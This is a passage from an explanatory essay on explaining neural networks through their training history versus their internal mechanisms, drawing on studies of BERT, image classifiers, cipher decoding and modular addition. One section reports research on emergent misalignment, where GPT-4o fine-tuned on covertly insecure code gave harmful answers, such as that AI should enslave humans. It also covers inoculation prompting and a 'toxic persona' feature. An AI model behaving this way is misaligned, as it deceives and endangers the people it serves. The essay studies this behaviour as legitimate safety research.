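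This is good evidence that the method found the right tokens, but the result isn't surprising. Anyone who knew what induction heads do could have guessed that a model wouldn't develop them if it got no credit for predicting repeated sequences. The intervention also somewhat changed how the model responded to other patterns, such as numbers and word endings.

A second experiment is more impressive, because its outcome is hard to guess. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" isn't. They left out of the training data every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify all the training data correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. The omitted strings show which rule it has learned, since only a model that counts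 would accept them.

When two solutions have the same loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise λ more for one rule than for the other. Strings like "(())))", which are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, seemed to make the nesting rule more complex. Other strings, with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, were supposed to do the same for the counting rule. Both rules reject all of these strings, so none of them is direct evidence for one rule over the other.

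Wang and Murfet then trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on the missing strings. A higher score means that more models check the nesting.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With extra almost-nested strings | 0.4% |
| With extra almost-equal strings | 49.7% |

Both changes worked in the intended direction, and the almost-nested strings made all 100 models use the counting rule. But the almost-equal strings were meant to work by raising λ for the counting rule. Instead, λ fell for both rules, and fell more for the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a calculation that assumes very small changes.

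The models trained on the original data also raise a problem for the comparison with Bayesian learning. When two rules have equal losses, the leading terms of the formula put the odds in favour of the simpler one at *n* to the power of the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of only 1, the odds are 10,000 to 1, so nearly every model should learn the same rule. But most of them counted, while some checked the nesting. Either the two values of λ were almost equal, or the random start and the order of the data mattered in a way the formula leaves out. Although the formula predicted which way the models would shift, it does not reliably predict how many would.

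### Beyond small models

These methods take a lot of computation. Estimating λ across training for the 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, and Hoogland and colleagues found that the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest models studied with λ or related measures are the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, according to Ji, Wang and Sun's *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the approach from text prediction to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with *regret*, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible reward.

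The measurement can be run on a large model without tracking anything real there. Ji and colleagues point out that earlier studies at this scale had no independently identified mechanism to compare it with. They supplied one for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the task of predicting the next closing bracket in nested strings, which the finished model gets right 59.5% of the time. Using interventions alone, they identified 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and larger blocks called MLPs) as a circuit for this task. They then measured how tightly the data constrain each component at all 154 checkpoints.

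Ji and colleagues first had to fix the sampling. With standard settings, the procedure moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained model. When the weights were pulled toward their trained values strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected almost only the pull. The researchers instead sampled only within a small region where the predictions stay nearly the same.

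In the finished model, estimates of λ ranked the components in roughly the same order as the damage done by removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. During training, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around each component changed along with that component's importance, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But each component's measure correlated almost as well, at 0.50, with the typical importance of all the components, so it mostly followed a trend across the whole model rather than changes specific to that component.

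Ji and colleagues' closest equivalent to λ, which counts constrained directions, was more specific to each component. Its changes between checkpoints correlated at 0.47 with changes in importance for components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for those inside it. They explain that the circuit grew stronger in directions the data already constrained. Similarly, changing a loss from *w*² to 100*w*² leaves λ at 1/2. A researcher who tracked only this count could have missed much of the circuit's growth.

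This result comes from one model on one artificial task, and λ may track the formation of other circuits better. But the correlation in the finished model also fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on naturally occurring text with brackets. Ji and colleagues hadn't identified the circuit for that kind of text, so they can't tell whether the measurement failed there or the model used different components.

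## When does history help, and when is the mechanism needed?

Ji and colleagues could interpret their measurements of training only with the help of a circuit they had identified by other means. Conversely, experiments on training have corrected what researchers believed about finished networks, in one case about grammar.

### Attention heads that follow grammar

A *masked language model* learns by filling in hidden words in a text, using the words on both sides. In BERT, a masked language model that Google released in 2018, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, when BERT has to fill in "nests" after "builds ugly", one head attends to "ugly", which describes the nests, and another to "builds", the verb that takes "nests" as its object. This pattern is called *syntactic attention structure*. By 2019, researchers had observed it in fully trained models and found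 that removing such heads did more damage than removing others.

Neither finding shows that a model needs these heads to learn grammar, since they could be vestigial or side effects of training. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* gives a further reason for doubt. Across 25 BERT models trained from different random starts, Saphra and her colleagues found no significant correlation between the strength of the structure and grammatical ability, though she notes that the models may have been too similar for one to show.

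Her title refers to an African bird whose eggs have elaborate individual markings. The markings help the bird tell its own eggs from those that cuckoo finches lay in its nest, though European scientists took them for camouflage. Some of the best evidence comes from bird species that spread to islands without such parasites, where their eggs lost the markings over later generations. The equivalent for a network is to change the training conditions and see what develops.

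In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Angelica Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues first trained BERT in the usual way from three random starts. At each checkpoint they measured how well the attention heads matched the grammatical structure of a sentence. They also tested grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should give the correct sentence a higher probability. The attention heads abruptly began to match grammatical structure at about step 20,000, and grammatical ability began to improve quickly soon afterwards.

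They then added a term to the loss:

- new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three random starts, were:

| Training | Loss | Language tasks (GLUE) | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
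| Structure penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The penalty stopped the structure from forming, and the models became worse at grammar. General damage to the models probably doesn't explain this, because rewarding the structure raised the loss even more but left the grammar score unchanged. Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary for grammatical ability. That is slightly too strong, because the penalised models kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5 on BLiMP. Chen and colleagues also accept that models eventually find other ways to represent some of what the structure provides.

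The last row suggests that the structure competes with something else useful. Under the penalty, the loss took an early downward turn at about step 6,000, apparently because the model was learning a different strategy. A brief penalty let the model start on that strategy and still develop the structure later, but the gain was small and no longer significant after longer training. The timing of the penalty's removal had a larger effect, which nobody could have learned from a finished BERT. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty in the middle of the early turn, and after a longer penalty the sudden rise in the structure never happened.

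### Neurons that matter mostly at the start

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond much more strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, than to others. Researchers measure this as:

- selectivity = (average activation for the favoured class − average for the rest) / (sum of the two averages)

A neuron's selectivity measures how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the others. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised selectivity during training to test whether classifiers need selective neurons. One network's accuracy rose by more than 2%. In another, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that networks improve when researchers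 prevent highly selective neurons from developing, and that such neurons may be vestigial.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the effect of penalizing selectivity on accuracy depends on when the penalty starts. When they trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data, selectivity rose sharply in every layer during the first pass. It stayed high in the last layers but fell within a few passes in the early and middle ones. They then applied a strong penalty to the early and middle layers only. Networks penalized from the start of training ended up considerably less accurate, while those penalized only after the first pass or later did almost as well as ordinary networks.

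So the selective neurons in those layers look like leftovers of something that helped. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that a network near the start of training is almost linear, and that selective neurons give it a crude shortcut to the right class. They don't know how this helps later training. When the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few passes, networks slowly recovered over 20 or more passes, so the early period does not fully determine the outcome. A weak penalty made little difference even when applied from the beginning. That may be why Leavitt and Morcos saw no harm, although they also used smaller networks and easier datasets.

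An engineer who wants to shrink a finished classifier only needs to know that it works without many of these neurons. Someone planning the next training run also needs to know when the neurons matter during training.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

We can sometimes predict a network's behaviour without looking at its parts or its checkpoints. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from an example in biology. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again months later, so one would expect it to have a good spatial memory. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that relies much less on stored seeds. A language model's main problem in training is to predict the next word of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the correct answer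 is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference.

Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, since the rule is just to shift each letter back by a fixed number of places. The reasoning uses Bayes' rule:

- P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

When a model has learned a cipher imperfectly, several messages remain plausible, so its answer depends partly on P(output), the general probability of the message. Only one message fits a given cipher text, so P(output) would be irrelevant if the model had learned the cipher perfectly. Suppose the model's decoding of the letters favours the right word by 20 to 1, but a wrong word is 100 times as common in that position. The combined odds then favour the wrong word by 5 to 1.

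McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. They took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some of the words to make less probable versions, and shuffled those to make very improbable ones. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences and 13% of the least probable. When it had to reverse the order of the words in a list, it scored 97% on the most probable outputs and 53% on the least probable. Common versions of a task were also easier than rare ones. Both models decoded much better with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with a shift of two, which is about 60 times rarer. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

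The same group tested o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It handled rare versions of tasks nearly as well as common ones, but a gap reappeared when the tasks were harder. It also used far more reasoning tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first, although it got at least 99.9% of both right.

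These are good predictions, because the researchers derived them from the training objective and then found failures that tests designed for people would probably have missed. They concern which cases are harder, so fewer such mistakes in newer models would not refute them. The account is less helpful for predicting how large the effects should be. One can attribute any improvement in o1-preview to training for reasoning and any remaining weakness to training for prediction, so almost any mixture of results would have fitted. People who decipher a smudged letter also favour likely words, so a bias towards probable text isn't unique to systems trained to predict it. An engineer who wanted to remove the bias from a finished model could not tell from the objective which parts to change.

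### One task, different algorithms

Knowing the objective and the data is also not always enough to predict how a network will perform its task. The network in the grokking study added numbers by adding angles on a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the *Clock* algorithm and show that similar networks, trained to add numbers modulo 59, often use a different one, which they call *Pizza*.

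The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints between 2 and 4 and between 1 and 5 lie in the direction of 3, and the midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9. Each of these pairs adds up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoints are all on the line from 3 to 9. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint is the centre of the clock for both 12 and 6 and 3 and 9, though the two pairs have different sums.

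If *a* and *b* are the numbers and *w* is the angle that stands for 1, the algorithms give a possible answer *c* these scores:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Clock score of the correct answer is always 1. On the 12-hour clock, its Pizza score is 0.87 for 2 + 4, 0.5 for 1 + 5 and 0 for 12 + 6. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether a network's scores depend on the distance between the inputs. The scores did depend on distance in a network whose attention heads had to give everything equal weight. When they isolated one circle at a time in that network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network made up for the weakness of each circle by using several. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and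 91.4% with three.

The Clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied how far the attention heads could depart from equal attention and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention became more flexible. Wider networks needed more flexible attention before they switched, and some networks used both algorithms at once. So the training recipe helps to predict the algorithm, but the researchers could discover this only because they had already worked out both mechanisms and knew how to recognise them. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the researchers left the others largely unexplained.

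In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) object that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Networks can't split up addition modulo 59 in exactly this way, because 59 is prime. Instead, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers that lie near one another on its own circle, and only the correct answer fits every group. McCracken and colleagues report this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They also show that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly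 proposes that the different architectures perform the same geometric operation through different intermediate steps.

Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes. The shared description is more useful for explanations that need to apply to new networks. The differences matter for predicting mistakes, since a Pizza network limited to one circle fails when the inputs are opposite each other on it, but a Clock network doesn't.

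### Same recipe, different abilities

Networks can differ in what they can do even when only the random seed changes. In 2019, McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence uses the same words but doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A developer can't tell from the training procedure or the standard test how a particular network will do on such pairs, so someone has to test the finished network on the right cases or find out what it relies on.

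Checkpoints can help explain such variation. Saphra recounts in The Gradient that she and her colleagues retrained text classifiers with different seeds and found clusters of models that handled unfamiliar inputs differently. The team could not tell from the finished classifiers alone whether one cluster simply contained slower learners that would join the better cluster with more training, so they examined several checkpoints. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, which suggests that they were stuck there, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

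### Same picture, different organisation

Two networks may produce the same output while one is much more orderly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks that draw a picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. Some come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks behind them to produce new pictures. Kumar and colleagues trained the others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

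A network can draw a symmetrical face by calculating how far each pixel is from the middle line and using that distance for both eyes. Another network could draw each eye with its own unrelated set of neurons. The faces look identical, but changing one weight can resize both eyes only in the network that uses the distance.

Kumar and colleagues call the orderly kind of organisation a *unified factored representation* and the other kind a *fractured entangled representation*, because the second splits up what belongs together and mixes what ought to be independent. The Picbreeder networks often had neurons for recognisable parts of the picture. The neurons in the networks trained by gradient descent tended to look like disorganised patchworks, and small changes to the weights spoiled the picture. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large modern networks may have the same problem.

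The way the pictures evolved probably explains some of the difference. Visitors chose among mutated versions, so a network was more likely to have descendants if its mutations changed the picture in a sensible way. Gradient descent optimized only for matching the target. But the comparison changes several things at once, including the learning method, the presence of a fixed target and the role of human taste, so it can't show which matters most. Kumar and colleagues call Picbreeder a toy domain and don't claim that its kind of search is better than ordinary training. Gradient descent also produced the small, readable circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models, so it doesn't always produce disorder.

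*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses pairs of these networks to study how networks lose old abilities when they learn something new. As its title indicates, orderly networks forget less. If the result extends beyond pictures, developers would have a reason to care about internal organisation even when two models give the same answers today.

### Emergent misalignment, explained both ways

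Researchers have studied one fault in language models through both the training data that produces it and the models' internal features. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a user's request for code with code that has security flaws, without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

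The researchers looked for the cause by changing the data. The effect did not appear when they fine-tuned the model on secure code, or on the insecure code with users in the examples requesting it for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough. The model seems to have learned from the examples' implication that the assistant harms people without telling them.

If that is right, other kinds of covertly harmful help should have the same effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues confirmed this later in 2025 with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Explaining the fault by the training data also suggests a way to prevent it, known as *inoculation prompting*. Daniel Tan and colleagues added an instruction to the training examples telling the model to be malicious, and left it out during testing. The bad behaviour spread much less,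 presumably because the instruction already accounted for the insecure code.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning. One of the features that had become more active responded most strongly to passages about morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising its activity made the original model misaligned, and lowering it made the fine-tuned models behave better. A developer could use this feature to monitor or adjust a finished model without knowing what data had caused the problem. The team also repaired models by fine-tuning them on a few hundred good examples, which doesn't require knowing about the feature.

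The two accounts are compatible. The original training had given the model a representation of bad characters, and training on insecure code made that representation more active. Each also covers something the other leaves out. The data comparisons don't show what to adjust in a finished model, and finding the feature doesn't explain why training on insecure code is harmless when the code is for a security class, which an engineer choosing data for the next model would want to know.

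Later work makes both accounts look less complete. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated rounds of harmful and corrective fine-tuning. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that both it and its repair were very sensitive to superficial properties of the data. The repair had seemed remarkably fast, but most of that speed disappeared once they controlled for response length. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to sudden changes in the small set of extra weights that this kind of fine-tuning adjusts. In these experiments, the changes did not consistently accompany bad behaviour. An internal signature found in a few training runs may therefore be an unreliable warning sign in others.

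There is also more than one kind of misalignment to explain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight open-weight models on thirteen harmful datasets, with harmless datasets for comparison, and measures eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment on Betley and colleagues' eight questions could differ in which kinds they showed. A repair that lowers the overall rate might therefore leave one kind almost unchanged.

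Some of the unevenness can be predicted from the model's state before the harmful fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong run that was better aligned overall while fitting the harmful data equally well. The fine-tuning changed activations in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions, which may partly explain why a narrow lesson spreads.

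### Which explanation for which purpose?

Comparing training runs is the most direct way to find out what produced a fault, which developers need to know to prevent it in the next model. If they have to repair an existing model by editing it, they need to know which parts to change. The cause of a single output is harder to establish, whether they study the model's training history or its mechanism.

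Responsibility depends partly on who chose the training data and what that person knew, and a model's parameters don't record either. If a company releases a model it fine-tuned on insecure code, investigators will learn more about the company's role from its training records than from the model's features. They might still need to understand the mechanism to find out whether a harmful answer came from the fine-tuning or from an unusual prompt.

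| Purpose | More useful explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour in a new case | The objective for broad tendencies, the mechanism for specific errors | Good on simple tasks: McCoy and colleagues predicted which ciphers GPT-4 would find hard, and OpenAI's researchers predicted bracket mistakes from a circuit |
| Find the cause of one output | The mechanism, with influential training examples as a supplement | Weak for large models: circuit tracing often fails, and influence estimates are unreliable |
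| Edit a finished model | The mechanism | Moderate: adjusting the "toxic persona" feature changed GPT-4o's behaviour, but a network can have several mechanisms for one ability |
| Prevent a fault in the next model | The history, especially comparisons between training runs | Good where researchers changed one thing at a time, as Betley and colleagues did with insecure code and Ranadive and colleagues did with selective neurons |
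| Assign responsibility | The history, including records of who chose the data | Argument only, with no experiments behind it |
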